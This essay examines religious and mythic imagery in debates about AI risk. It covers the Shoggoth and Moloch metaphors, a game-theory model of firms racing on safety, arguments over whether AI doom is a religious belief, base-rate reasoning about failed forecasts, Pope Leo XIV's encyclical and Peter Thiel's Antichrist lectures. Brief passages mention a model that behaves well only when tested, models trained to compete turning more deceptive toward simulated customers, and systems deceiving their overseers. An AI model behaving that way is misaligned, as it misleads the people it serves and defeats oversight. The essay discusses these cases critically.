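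On this evidence, assistant training is better described as selecting a character than as hiding a monster. The character affects the model's behaviour on many kinds of tasks while it is in place, so it isn't superficial even though it is easy to replace. The experiments can't rule out a hidden agent that behaves well whenever anyone is testing it. They also provide little evidence about what happens when a developer rewards a model for results over very long periods of training, which could produce habits that belong to no character in the original training text.

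### Moloch and the two firms

In the Hebrew Bible, Moloch is a god to whom people sacrifice their children. Allen Ginsberg made him the spirit of industrial America in his poem *Howl*, with the line "Moloch whose mind is pure machinery!" In the blog essay *Meditations on Moloch*, Alexander (2014) used Ginsberg's version to answer the question of who keeps the present system going if everyone hates it. Language Log's *"Moloch's bargain"?* quotes his explanation that nobody literally thinks an ancient demon is responsible. He argued that treating the system as a person makes it more obvious that no person is in charge.

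He wrote about competition in which anyone can gain an advantage by giving up something they value. Those who give it up get ahead, the rest have to follow, and everyone ends up in the same relative position as before but without the thing they gave up.

A small game shows how this could happen in AI. Suppose two firms, A and B, compete for a market worth 12. Each can either be careful or rush. If both make the same choice, each gets 6. If only one rushes, it gets 10 and the other gets 2. Each firm that rushes also adds to the risk of an accident, at an expected cost of 3 to each firm.

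| | B is careful | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | A gets 6, B gets 6 | A gets −1, B gets 7 |
| A rushes | A gets 7, B gets −1 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

Whatever B does, A is better off by 1 if it rushes. It gets 7 instead of 6 if B is careful, and 0 instead of −1 if B isn't. The same is true for B, so both rush, still share the market equally, and get 0 each instead of the 6 each they would have got by being careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and when the players are states, people tend to call it an arms race. The table leaves out the harm the accident would do to everybody else.

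This Moloch is fairly easy to beat. A fine of 2 for rushing would turn the gain of 1 into a loss of 1, and each firm would then earn 6. Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* objects that Alexander seems to assume complete selfishness, and suggests that 95% selfishness would change the outcome. It wouldn't in this game, because rushing earns a firm 1 more and leaves its rival with 7 less, so a firm will hold back only if it gives its rival's interests more than one-eighth of the weight in its decision. If the gain from rushing were smaller, a weight of 5% could be enough.

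The result also depends on how bad the accident is. Suppose it lowers each firm's payoff by 10, and one rushing firm is enough to cause it. A firm that rushes alone now gets 0 instead of 6, so neither wants to go first. But if B is already rushing, A gets −4 by rushing too and −8 by holding back. Both firms may then stay careful or both may rush, depending on what each expects the other to do. They would need a reliable way to check on each other more than a fine. Calling both situations "Moloch" hides this difference, which matters a lot if the accident is extinction.

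The general idea has some experimental support. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models to win over customers, voters and social media users, all simulated by language models. A 6.3% rise in sales came with 14% more deceptive marketing, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. The experiment supports Alexander's account of what competition rewards, but it doesn't test the two-firm game, because no firm had to choose between speed and safety.

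Alexander hoped for a remedy much grander than a fine, a "Gardener" strong enough to end such competition and devoted to human values. He wanted a good god to defeat the bad one, and a company could easily offer that as a reason to build a superintelligence first.

### Objections to the monsters

A common complaint is that supernatural images excuse companies from responsibility. Maas makes a similar point about calling AI a black box, which can hide the human decisions behind a system and make it seem unalterable. The complaint fits some of these images better than others. In Musk's story, the man with the pentagram is clearly to blame. In January 2023, another Twitter user gave the masked Shoggoth a speech bubble in which it attributes its behaviour to its creators' engineering, and Goujon and Ricci take this as an accusation against OpenAI. The complaint fits Moloch better, because an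 executive can plead that competition left him no choice. But legislators can change the payoffs in that game, and firms can lobby for or against the change.

The political scientist Henry Farrell thinks the monster draws attention to the wrong danger. In *Shoggoths amongst us* (2023), which followed an article he wrote with the statistician Cosma Shalizi, he argues that markets and bureaucracies are Shoggoths too. They condense more human knowledge than anyone could grasp, and they can crush people without malice. A language model does something similar with human writing, so Farrell would rather study how it will change those older systems than imagine a slave revolt. This helpfully corrects the idea that the thing under the mask is alien. He also claims that such systems can't make choices on their own behalf, which was easier to accept in 2023, before companies set models to work for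 hours as agents.

Critics also suspect that the images flatter the people who build AI. The Distributed AI Research Institute, founded by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, called talk of dangerously God-like AI "hype" that helps companies attract attention and money. Hogarth replied that present and future harms overlap and that people should tackle both. That doesn't really answer the charge of flattery, and his own essay partly supports it by listing a place in history among the builders' motives. Somebody who wants to be remembered may find the idea of making a god attractive. But Hogarth was asking an industry he had invested in to slow down, and a claim that helps a company can still be true. Gebru herself has used the image as a warning, telling developers not to "attempt to build a God".

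Another problem with the Shoggoth is that its author, Lovecraft, was a racist who feared that immigrants would overwhelm white Americans. His Shoggoths are slaves who rise against their masters, the Old Ones. *The LLM shoggoth meme is weirder than you think*, an essay on LessWrong, admits the racism but disputes the common view that he made everything inhuman evil. His narrator comes to pity the Old Ones and declares that "they were men". This is a fair reading of the novella, but the problem remains because the narrator pities the slaveholders. The essay also finds some sympathy for the Shoggoths, and considers their creation the greatest injustice done to them.

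Most people who share the meme are probably not thinking about slavery. @TetraspaceWest wanted a recognizable picture of something inhuman and incomprehensible, and staff at Lightcone, the organisation that runs LessWrong, say "I asked shoggoth" to remind themselves not to treat a chatbot as a person. But the backstory can affect the argument once somebody raises it. If AI is a resentful slave, the obvious remedy is stronger chains, and the question of whether anyone should make such a creature gets ignored. Elizabeth Bear uses the material differently in *Shoggoths in Bloom* (2008), where a Black professor who faces racism himself studies the creatures. An uglier variant of the meme, "Shoggoth girlfriend", shows women as manipulative monsters behind a pleasant mask.

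Moloch also appears in conspiracy theories that accuse secret elites of worshipping him and sacrificing children. The American broadcaster Alex Jones has linked him to the owl statue at Bohemian Grove, a private men's retreat in California. Alexander used the name for a bad result that nobody planned or wanted. But a listener who knows it only from conspiracy theories will think he means that somebody is serving a demon, and may look for the culprits. "Race to the bottom" describes the same situation without that risk.

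## Is the fear of AI catastrophe a form of religious belief?

Some critics think that replacing the word "demon" with plainer language would change very little, because the forecast of AI catastrophe has a religious shape either way. The historian Nils Gilman (2026), in *Immanentizing the Eschaton, Nerd Edition*, used Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic to introduce a conversation about "singularities, raptures". The essayist Sam Kahn (2026), in *Technofuturism is an Apocalyptic Religion That Wants to Kill Us All*, made a similar charge of religious thinking against AI optimists. He read Elon Musk's prediction that money would not matter in 2036 as a preacher's vision of the lion lying down with the lamb rather than an economic forecast.

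### Heaven in a machine

Although people commonly use "apocalypse" to mean a catastrophe, in religion it is a revelation about the end of the present world, and is mostly good news for the faithful. In *Apocalyptic AI*, the scholar of religion Robert Geraci (2008) identified three elements of early Jewish and Christian apocalypticism: people feel alienated in the present world, long for a heavenly one to replace it, and expect to live there in purified bodies. He found all three in popular science books about robots.

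In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2010) compared religious texts with writing about AI. His religious sources included the Book of Revelation, the letters of Paul and Jewish texts such as 4 Ezra and 2 Baruch. His AI sources were mainly four books published between 1988 and 2005, two by the roboticist Hans Moravec and two by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Both men expect a "singularity", when machine intelligence very rapidly overtakes human intelligence.

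| | Ancient apocalypses | Moravec and Kurzweil |
|---|---|---|
| What is wrong now | evil powers make good people suffer | human bodies learn slowly, forget quickly and die |
| What brings the change | God's plan, fixed in advance | the evolution of technology, which nobody can stop |
| The new world | a kingdom free of evil | cyberspace, spreading until the universe is one thinking computer |
| Who lives there | the faithful, in angelic bodies | human minds copied into machines |
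| The dead | God raises them | computers simulate them so closely that they count as the same people |

The resemblance is striking, especially because nearly all the writers on robotics reject the God of the Bible. Geraci interviewed roboticists, AI researchers and devotees of the online world Second Life for a book also called *Apocalyptic AI*, in which he argued that these ideas had helped steer American research money towards robots.

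Geraci also uses Japan to show that engineers don't have to tell this story. When the first industrial robots arrived in Japanese factories, Shinto priests often performed rituals for them. The roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the Buddha-nature, though he denied that anyone can be sure a robot will ever be conscious. Geraci concludes that a society's religion affects how people receive a technology, even if they don't think of themselves as religious. This is plausible, but he is comparing a few American bestsellers with Japanese factory customs, which illustrates the claim more than it tests it.

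### Does doom fit the pattern?

Nearly all of Geraci's evidence concerns paradise. In *The AI Apocalypse*, the writer Ruby Thelot (2026) applies the pattern to doom as well, in six steps: a soiled world, a prophecy, tribulation, a threat to everyone's survival, a rescue and a utopia. In the AI version, people lose their jobs, then a misaligned superintelligence threatens humanity, and finally a few technologists save everyone by solving alignment.

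Part of this fit comes from combining the views of two groups. The prophecy in Thelot's second step, that AI will free people from their mortal bodies, is Kurzweil's, while the threat in the fourth step comes from people who think Kurzweil is badly wrong about what a superintelligence would do. Some people believe both the prophecy and the threat. Ben Landau-Taylor, in Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026), describes Eliezer Yudkowsky as expecting extinction unless alignment works on the first try, in which case the AI would create a permanent utopia. But Landau-Taylor also notes that Christian movements awaiting the Last Judgment hoped for a perfect society, whereas in most modern fears about technology the outcome is ruin.

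There are two further differences. Revelation promises that the faithful will be saved, but an AI that killed everyone would also kill the people who had predicted it. The apocalypses Geraci describes are inevitable, while even MIRI thinks policy could still prevent extinction. Jonah would be a closer biblical model. He told the people of Nineveh that their city would fall in forty days, but they repented and God spared it.

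### Singler among the hopeful and the afraid

Beth Singler, who studies digital religion at the University of Zurich, attended a two-day transhumanist conference in March 2016 to observe the participants. Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing and death. About sixty people came, most of them young men studying philosophy or science. One speaker wanted to end suffering in all sentient beings, partly by altering people to be happier from birth. Singler suggested to the organizers that their search for the ultimate ground of "the good" sounded like talk about God, and they strongly denied it.

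Her source for despair was LessWrong, the forum that Yudkowsky founded. Of the members who answered a question about religion in 2016, 84% held no religious views. Her main example was a 2010 post known as Roko's Basilisk. According to the post, a future AI devoted to human welfare would have reason to punish anyone who had known it was possible and had not helped to build it, if necessary by tormenting a simulated copy of that person. Yudkowsky banned the subject, saying that the post had done some readers "actual psychological damage". Some members said they had already come across the idea in Sunday school.

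However, the basilisk is unrepresentative of AI pessimism. It threatens people who fail to build a superintelligence, whereas most people who expect extinction want to stop anyone from building one. Evidence from one conference and one forum can show that some people who reject religion have such hopes and fears, but not how common this is.

At a recent debate in Britain, according to The Korea Daily's *AI Doomsday* (2026), Singler compared the singularity to the Rapture, in which God lifts the chosen up to heaven, and asked why people keep describing AI's future as either salvation or annihilation. She said she was questioning how people describe the risks, not whether AI is dangerous. Stephen Croft, a former Bishop of Oxford, replied that leaders had ignored warnings for a decade and that religious-sounding language was no reason to keep ignoring them. Singler also told the student interviewer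 Louis Brickell, in *Why AI Can't Escape Religion*, that "religion" should not be a dirty word. In her view, people who laugh at religion while borrowing its vocabulary lose thousands of years of thought about the same questions and a chance to examine themselves.

### Three claims

Someone who calls the fear of AI a religion may mean that its stories resemble religious ones in form, that its believers resemble religious believers in psychology, or that its forecast is false. Scholars have good evidence of the resemblance in form, at least for the hopeful version, and some evidence of the resemblance in psychology. People often jump from these similarities to the claim that the forecast is false. Geraci didn't in 2010, when he wrote that the promises mattered to public debate whether or not they were plausible. Thelot comes close, inferring from the similarities that "the warnings are of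 less concern in the making of policy".

Religious imagery in a warning doesn't show whether the warning is true. In 1932 T. A. Rickard, a writer on mining whom Landau-Taylor quotes, warned that modern weapons might destroy civilization. He referred to Nineveh, Belshazzar's feast and the Gadarene swine, and feared "a demon it might invoke but could not exorcise". The same year, the British politician Stanley Baldwin told Parliament that air power would wipe out European civilization in the next war. Bombers burned London, Dresden and Tokyo in that war, but civilization survived. The forecasts were half right, and nobody could have used the biblical allusions to tell which half.

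The argument from psychology is better, because it gives a reason to discount what believers say. Suppose some people long for the end of the world and would predict it whatever the facts were. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for changing one's mind on new evidence, shows what their warning is worth:

odds of danger after the warning = odds before × (chance they would warn if the danger is real ÷ chance they would warn if it isn't)

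If people would warn of an AI catastrophe whether or not the danger were real, their warnings should not change a listener's estimate of the risk. Someone who put it at 5% before hearing them should still put it at 5%, not zero. Other evidence still counts too. A researcher's religious upbringing may influence which experiments she runs, but it does not affect where a coin-collecting agent goes after she moves the coin.

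The artist and scholar Dejan Grba makes a harsher case in *Insidious Imaginaries* (2025). He finds the field full of science fiction, business interests and bad ethics, and says that in many of its stories one could replace "superintelligence" with "magic", "miracle" or "deity" without changing the meaning. The substitution works quite well for Kurzweil's idea of the universe waking up, but badly for instrumental convergence, since a deity has no need to gather resources. Grba's better objection is that nobody has explained how a superintelligence would come about, which he considers a gap in Nick Bostrom's argument. But that is an objection to the argument itself and doesn't depend on any resemblance to religion.

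### Fifty failed forecasts

The critics have a stronger argument that doesn't depend on religion. People have predicted the end of the world many times, and it has never come. In *Engineering Prophecies* (2018), Geraci asked why anyone should believe the latest apocalyptic visions when none had yet come true. He admitted that a graph of computing speed is better evidence than a dream, but doubted that a program suggesting replies to emails was leading to godlike machines. That example has dated badly. Croft said in November 2026 that AI companies themselves had been surprised by the pace of progress and kept revising their estimates of when AGI would arrive. A looser version of the argument includes every scare about anything new. In *the doomers were right*, algon33 notes that Yann LeCun has compared fears of AI doom to old fears about coffee.

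Landau-Taylor gives the fullest version. He lists disasters that many people expected technology to cause after 1918, and sets out the life cycle of such fears. Experts first identify something that really would end civilization if it went far enough. Some of them then describe vividly, with careful qualifications, how it could happen within a decade or two. Activists and journalists drop the qualifications. After twenty or thirty years the public loses interest, usually without anyone having refuted the original argument. He thinks AI is at an early stage of this cycle.

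How much should such a record count? The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule for cases in which the record is all there is to go on. If something has happened *s* times in *n* trials, then

chance that it happens next time = (*s* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2)

The rule comes from treating every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely at the start. This amounts to adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, so something that has never happened still gets a chance above zero. After 50 failed forecasts of doom, the next one has a 1 in 52 chance of coming true, or about 2%.

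This is lower than Evan Hubinger's figure of more than 10%, but it is still worrying, because a 1 in 52 chance of losing eight billion people amounts to about 150 million expected deaths. But the rule is very generous to people who predict the end of the world, since it gives the first of them a one in two chance of being right. Someone who started at 1 in 100, and held that view as firmly as if it rested on 100 past cases, would put the chance at 1 in 150, or 0.7%, after the 50 failed predictions.

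### What belongs on the list

The number 50 was only an example, and the result depends heavily on what one counts. Landau-Taylor's main list has about eight entries: ever more powerful weapons, nuclear explosions, fallout, nuclear winter, overpopulation, exhausted resources, pollution and global warming. Thelot prefers a Wikipedia list of more than 200 predicted dates for the end of the world, most of them religious.

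| Forecasts counted as failures | Number | Laplace's chance for the next |
|---|---|---|
| Palladium's list without the three about nuclear war | 5 | 1 in 7, or 14% |
| Palladium's whole list | 8 | 1 in 10, or 10% |
| The example above | 50 | 1 in 52, or 1.9% |
| The list that Thelot cites | 200 | 1 in 202, or 0.5% |

So applied to Landau-Taylor's own list, the rule gives about the same figure that alarmed people when Hubinger gave it. Landau-Taylor doesn't make this calculation, and he would probably object, correctly, that eight cases are too few to prove much.

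The three nuclear entries should arguably be left out, because they forecast what a large nuclear war would do, and nobody has fought one. Landau-Taylor also doubts them on other grounds, such as that smoke from Canadian wildfires in 2017 cleared from the upper atmosphere faster than the models behind nuclear winter had predicted. But that is evidence about smoke, and it would count even if every other prophet in history had been right. Pollution is an awkward entry too. The rivers are cleaner partly because wealthy countries required factories to clean up in the 1970s, so the forecast may have failed as Jonah's did, because people heeded the warning.

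Comparing AI forecasts with other classes of predictions gives different answers. *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, a 2005 post on a futurist mailing list, asks why one should compare a forecast with earlier forecasts of unprecedented events rather than with all predictions about technology, or with predictions by people whose names end in N. Whoever chooses the class usually has a good idea of what the comparison will show. Yudkowsky made a similar complaint in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, after another LessWrong member had dismissed the singularity by grouping it with all beliefs in the coming of a new world. Judging a case by the record of similar cases works well when many past cases differ little from the new one, as in estimating how late a project will finish. Grba says that superintelligence would be a unique event, so nobody can check predictions of it against precedents.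 He intends this as a criticism of the forecasters, but it also means that the failure of earlier predictions can't be used against them.

Data exist for one relevant class, past predictions about AI. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), examined 257 such predictions going back to the 1950s, 95 of which gave some idea of when AI would arrive. The experts disagreed widely with one another, and their predictions looked no different from those of non-experts or from past predictions that had already failed. This is a good reason to distrust any predicted date for superintelligence, including a distant one, but it has no bearing on whether a superintelligence would be safe.

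Laplace's rule also assumes that each trial is like the last. Landau-Taylor himself rejects this assumption when he says that technology's power to destroy grows over time and people are surely closer to catastrophe now than in 1918. He recommends judging each forecast on its technical merits. So the record is a reason to demand an argument with no missing steps before believing in any particular doom.

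### The forecasts nobody could have recorded

People can only look back on failed forecasts of human extinction, because nobody would have survived a correct one. Suppose that 50 such forecasts had each had a 10% chance of coming true. The chance of surviving all of them would be 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. An observer on another planet could therefore take 50 failures as strong evidence that the true risk was much lower than 10%, but human survivors would see 50 failures whatever the risk had been. Survivors clearly can't treat this record like a record of coin tosses, though philosophers disagree about how much they can infer from having survived.

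This reply applies to fewer predictions than it seems to. Baldwin predicted the end of European civilization, and the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted mass starvation in the 1970s. If either had been right, plenty of people would have survived to record it, so their failures count against them as any failed prediction would. Most of Landau-Taylor's examples are of this kind.

Anyone who predicts human extinction can also make this reply. Someone who says a comet will kill us all next week can correctly point out that no such forecast could be on record as having come true. This removes one objection to the prediction but gives no reason to believe it, and the same applies to predictions of extinction from AI.

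Landau-Taylor complains that careful forecasters escape refutation because they speak only of possible scenarios. He has a point about Yudkowsky, who habitually avoids giving dates. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario published in 2025, was easier to refute because it gave 2027 as the single most likely year for AGI, and its team's median estimates ranged from 2028 to 2032. The case for danger also includes claims that researchers can test before any catastrophe, such as whether training produces goals that nobody intended, or whether more capable systems deceive their overseers more often. If the results stayed reassuring as systems improved, the case would weaken. The followers of the American preacher William Miller, who expected Christ to return in October 1844, had no comparable way to test their belief before that date.

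## How have the Tower of Babel and the Antichrist entered the politics of AI?

Two prominent Christians have used biblical imagery to argue about rules for AI. Pope Leo XIV called for rules in May 2026 in *Magnifica Humanitas*, his first encyclical, or formal letter on Church teaching, and compared the wrong kind of AI development to the Tower of Babel. The investor Peter Thiel, who co-founded PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir, warns against such rules. Since 2025 he has argued that people who want worldwide control of AI are helping to prepare the way for the Antichrist, who in Christian teaching is the final opponent of Christ and deceives the world before the end.

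### The tower and the wall

In Genesis, all people speak one language and set out to build a city with a tower that reaches to heaven. They want to make a name for themselves and stay together. God confuses their language, and they scatter and stop building. In the Book of Nehemiah, a Jewish official at the Persian court gets permission to go to Jerusalem and rebuild its ruined walls. He divides the work among priests, goldsmiths, merchants, a perfume maker and a man who works alongside his daughters, and they finish in 52 days.

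Leo offers two building sites, the Tower of Babel and Nehemiah's wall, as alternatives for AI. He uses "Babel syndrome" to describe building in which a few people hold the power, efficiency counts for more than human dignity, and differences between people disappear. He connects it with a "technocratic paradigm", in which a full life means having more, "reducing weakness, eliminating uncertainty and exerting total control". Nehemiah's wall stands for shared work in which many people have a say. It also illustrates subsidiarity, the Catholic principle that decisions belong at the most local level able to handle them. Leo asks Christians and "all people of goodwill" to get their hands dirty on the construction site.

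He is mostly concerned with harms that people do to each other with AI. He writes about unemployment, disinformation and biased algorithms, and about the people who label data or supply the materials for chips. He says nobody may hand lethal or otherwise irreversible decisions to a machine. He also wants an international framework to curb the technological arms race, and politics "capable of slowing things down when everything is accelerating".

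Leo's most original point is that giving AI better morals won't solve the problem "if that morality is determined by a few", because whoever controls the systems will impose a moral vision on everyone else. Alignment researchers usually ask whether a system will do what its makers intend. A system could pass that test and still be a Babel in Leo's sense if its makers were a handful of companies that nobody else could question.

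The story of Babel suits this worry about domination, although Genesis doesn't say that a few people were in charge. The builders all agree, and God breaks up their unity, so a critic could turn the story against Leo's own call for common international rules. Babel works much less well as an image of losing control of AI, because all the trouble comes from the builders and God, not from the tower.

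### No word on extinction

The encyclical doesn't discuss human extinction or use the terms "superintelligence" or "artificial general intelligence". In *Pope Leo XIV is concerned about AI*, Haggstrom welcomes much of the text but calls this omission "bizarre" in such a wide-ranging document on the risks of AI. He fears readers will conclude that the danger is too remote to deserve attention.

Leo comes closest to discussing loss of control in paragraph 98, where he writes that developers "cultivate" AI systems more than they build them, and that even the designers have only a limited understanding of how the systems work. Researchers who worry about extinction start from the same fact. But Leo uses it to call for more science and moral discernment, and doesn't ask what such systems might do.

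Haggstrom finds a likely explanation in the next paragraph, where Leo says that AI only imitates certain functions of human intelligence, and that it has no body, feels no joy or pain, and doesn't understand what it produces. Haggstrom suggests that someone who believes this may easily assume that AI could never challenge humanity's position. If Leo did reason this way, he was mistaken, because a system can be dangerous without an inner life, just as the coin-collecting agent could go to the wrong place without feeling anything about coins.

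There is some evidence against this explanation. According to Transformer's *What the Pope got wrong*, the Vatican's earlier document *Antiqua et Nova* (January 2025) discussed artificial general intelligence and catastrophic risk. That document also denied that AI has intelligence in the human sense, so this view evidently doesn't prevent the Church from discussing catastrophe. Popes write encyclicals to last, so Leo may have avoided predictions that could look foolish in a few decades. He does warn that any statement about AI may quickly go out of date.

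Haggstrom also thinks it very likely that AI generated large parts of the text. He cites two reports that reached this conclusion, one of which named Anthropic's Claude as the most likely assistant. If they are right, one company's model helped write a warning about companies that impose their moral vision on everyone. He doesn't object to using AI to polish a draft, but he is uneasy about letting it influence documents that may affect humanity's strategy for AI.

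### From fear to world government

Thiel gave four lectures on the Antichrist at the Commonwealth Club in San Francisco in September and October 2025. The Christian non-profit Acts 17 Collective organized them, and Fortune's *Peter Thiel is delivering 4 private sold-out lectures* (2025) reported that they would be off the record. Recordings leaked, and Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* gives a fairly friendly account of the lectures. Thiel spoke on the subject again near the Vatican in March 2026. He has also written two essays with his friend Sam Wolfe for *First Things*, a conservative American religious magazine.

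Thiel's argument starts from a fear he shares with the people he attacks. In the first essay, *Voyages to the End of the World* (First Things, 2025), he and Wolfe say that science kept most of its early promises but also gave people the means to end the world by producing nuclear weapons. People have since come to fear AI, climate change and bioweapons as well as nuclear war.

People who fear a worldwide catastrophe then look for a worldwide authority to prevent it. Thiel and Wolfe cite a 1946 propaganda film, *One World or None?*, whose narrator demands that the United Nations control atomic energy everywhere and calls this a matter of life or death. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that built the atomic bomb, agreed that there could be no permanent peace without world government.

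A ruler who wanted such power would therefore have a reason to keep people frightened. Thiel and Wolfe find this idea in the comic *Watchmen*, in which a billionaire fakes an alien invasion, killing millions in New York. The Americans and Soviets then form a world government to protect the planet. In the lectures, Thiel said the Antichrist would take over the world in a similar way, by talking constantly about Armageddon and promising peace and safety.

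He thinks nobody could escape such a state and that parts of it already exist. He told the San Francisco audience that tax treaties, financial surveillance and the sanctions system had made it "quite difficult to hide one's money". He also thinks a world state would stop scientific progress, and he sees AI as the only promising way out of stagnation. On this view, a global halt to AI would be about the worst possible policy.

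Thiel and Wolfe conclude that the old question "One world or none?" really means "Antichrist or Armageddon?" They answer "neither" and say a Christian should pray for "new miracles, new technologies, and strange new possibilities". This is the weakest part of the argument, because a new technology could also cause Armageddon. In the lectures, Thiel declined to offer a formula for resisting the Antichrist and told people to think for themselves.

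### Yudkowsky and Bostrom as legionnaires

In the first lecture, Thiel said that the Antichrist of the seventeenth or eighteenth century would have been an evil scientist, while today's would be "a Luddite who wants to stop all science". Gizmodo reported that he gave Eliezer Yudkowsky and the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg as examples. In the second lecture, he called Thunberg, Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom "legionnaires of the Antichrist" because, he said, they "argue for world government to stop science".

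The concern has some basis in both cases. Yudkowsky wants an international agreement to stop companies from training the most powerful AI systems, and in 2023 he wrote that governments should be willing to bomb a data centre that violated it. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom argued that if some invention made mass destruction easy, protecting civilization might require extremely effective policing and much stronger global governance. An authority able to inspect every large data centre, or watch every private laboratory, would have enormous power.

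But neither Yudkowsky nor Bostrom wants to stop science. Yudkowsky hopes people will one day build a safe superintelligence, and he expects wonderful things from it. Bostrom warned in the same paper that the powers he described could lead to tyranny. According to Gizmodo, Thiel used to take Yudkowsky's project seriously enough to fund it.

### What the biblical passages say

The word "antichrist" appears in the Bible only in the letters of John. The full figure comes from combining those letters with other passages, such as those about the tyrant in the Book of Daniel and the "man of sin" in Paul's second letter to the Thessalonians. Early Christian writers did much of this combining, so Thiel is following an old practice when he does the same. Four passages matter most to his argument about world government.

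| What Thiel takes from it | Passage | What the passage says |
|---|---|---|
| The Antichrist gains power by talking about Armageddon | Matthew 24:6 | Jesus tells his disciples that they will hear of wars, should not be troubled, and should know that the end has not yet come |
| He promises peace and safety | 1 Thessalonians 5:3 | When people say "Peace and safety", sudden destruction will come upon them |
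| Nobody can escape his financial system | Revelation 13:16–17 | Nobody may buy or sell without the mark of the beast |
| Something holds him back for now | 2 Thessalonians 2:6–7 | An unnamed force restrains the "man of sin" until it is out of the way |

The first two passages don't support the conclusions Thiel draws from them. In Matthew, Jesus does warn about false Christs in nearby verses, but he doesn't say that they will win power by spreading fear of war. The verse in 1 Thessalonians mentions neither the Antichrist nor a government. Paul says that the day of the Lord will come like a thief in the night, and he tells his readers to stay awake and sober. The people who say "Peace and safety" in his letter feel secure, whereas Thiel has in mind campaigners who keep saying that everyone is in danger.

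Thiel could reply that the campaigners promise safety after a treaty, and that people will relax once they have one. The verse could be used this way, but he has to add the treaty himself.

The restraining force is hard to identify too. Thiel uses Paul's Greek word for it, *katechon*, and told his audience that the United States was the natural candidate for both katechon and Antichrist. A theologian writing for USC Dornsife points out that Paul never explains what the force is, and concludes that Thiel's reading reveals more about Silicon Valley than about Paul. According to Farrow's *Corrupting the Katechon*, Thiel's interest in the subject comes partly from the German jurist Carl Schmitt, whose ideas he learned about decades ago from the Austrian theologian Wolfgang Palaver.

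### Rome and the two popes

Thiel's lectures in Rome annoyed many people. *Peter Thiel brings his Antichrist lectures to Rome* (Bove, 2026) reported that some Italian politicians called his ideas "scandalous". The Catholic universities that had at first seemed to be involved denied any official connection. The priest Paolo Benanti, who had advised Pope Francis on AI, compared the project to a "theological regime change", according to e-flux's *The Algorithm and the Antichrist* (2026). He also published an essay whose title asked whether Thiel should be burned at the stake. Thiel later remarked drily that the heresy was a political one, against the liberal consensus.

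Benanti had written in Transformer that nobody should develop superintelligence without sufficient oversight, so he can't easily be dismissed as someone who thinks AI is harmless or who wants to stop it. As a Catholic priest who takes the Antichrist seriously as doctrine and also wants AI companies to be held accountable, he is hard to fit into Thiel's scheme.

Thiel answered his Roman critics in July 2026 with the second essay, *The Pope and the Antichrist*, published in First Things. He and Wolfe argue that Pope Benedict XVI, who died in 2022, privately believed that he was living in the end times. They have some evidence. In a 2015 letter, Benedict wrote that "the power of the Antichrist is expanding", and he told his biographer in 2018 that it was natural to fear this power. He also liked to cite a 1900 story by the Russian philosopher Vladimir Solovyov, in which the Antichrist is a pacifist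 who writes a bestseller on universal peace.

The essay then becomes much more speculative. Thiel and Wolfe ask whether Benedict suspected his successor, Francis, and decide that he instead had in mind Hans Küng, a liberal theologian who wanted the world's religions to agree on a common ethic for the sake of peace. Küng taught at the University of Tübingen, which gives the Antichrist an honorary degree in Solovyov's story. Benedict never named Küng, and the Tübingen connection is weak evidence. Appia Institute's *Thiel, Pope Benedict, and the Fate of U.S. Catholicism* (2026) argues that Thiel misunderstands Benedict and is recruiting him for American politics. Farrow also disputes the essay's opening claim that nobody else is talking about the Antichrist.

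Solovyov's story is also an awkward source for Thiel. *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) retells how the Antichrist calls a council and offers each branch of Christianity something it has always wanted. Most of the delegates accept. Then an old monk exposes him by asking what he believes about Christ, which he can't answer. The Antichrist's peace plans only make him popular. Applying Solovyov's test to a supporter of AI treaties would therefore mean asking about their faith, and Pope Leo would presumably pass.

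### Whose interests?

Lichtenberg's main objection is that Thiel's Antichrist looks "exactly like the people who want to regulate Peter Thiel". Palantir sells surveillance and data systems to governments, and Thiel was an early backer of dozens of AI companies. He had opposed regulation on economic and political grounds for decades before he gave a religious reason. (Lichtenberg finds more about regulators in the July essay than is there. It mentions AI once, in a list of things that young people fear, and the attack on AI campaigners comes from the lectures.)

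The coincidence is a good reason to check Thiel's argument carefully, but it doesn't show that the argument is wrong. Lichtenberg accepts that Thiel may be sincere, and the theologian Massimo Faggioli told National Catholic Reporter that Thiel truly believes these are the end times. The more damaging problem is that the interest seems to affect which dangers Thiel notices. He complains about financial surveillance, yet a tyrant who wanted to watch everyone would find Palantir's products useful. According to Reason, the columnist Ross Douthat raised this with him directly.

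Thiel's defenders mostly argue that he deserves a hearing. In *Taking Thiel Seriously on the Antichrist*, Joe Lonsdale, who founded Palantir with Thiel and has been his friend for almost 25 years, points to his record of unpopular bets that paid off, such as the first investment in Facebook and early support for Donald Trump. Thiel has often seen things before other people did, but a talent for picking companies is poor evidence about the meaning of Paul's letters. WORLD's column *Peter Thiel talks about the Antichrist* makes the better point that fears of apocalypse are widespread today, usually in secular language, so it isn't that strange for a Christian to discuss them in biblical terms.

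The best defence of Thiel's view doesn't rely on the Antichrist. *Reason* compares his view to that of the historian Robert Higgs, who argued in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that governments gain power during emergencies. A world body with authority over computing could outlive its purpose or fall into bad hands. Leo worries about concentrated power, so he should worry about this too. Anyone who proposes such a body should explain who would control it and how a country could leave.

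### Arguing with builders and with legionnaires

The two images affect debate very differently. Leo criticizes the people building Babel, but he also offers them an alternative, which is to work on the wall. AI executives who dislike the comparison can respond by letting outsiders inspect their systems or help decide what values those systems follow. People with no technical training can work on the wall too, as the perfume maker did.

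The drawback of this generosity is that Leo says little about who should build which section. Transformer asks whether the head of an AI company would rather receive an encyclical that lectures him about data sovereignty and water use or one that forbids releasing any new frontier model without an independent evaluation. It argues that Leo delivered the first. Leo does call for "rigorous evaluation" and sometimes for a slower pace, but a legislator would need to do a lot more work to turn that into a rule.

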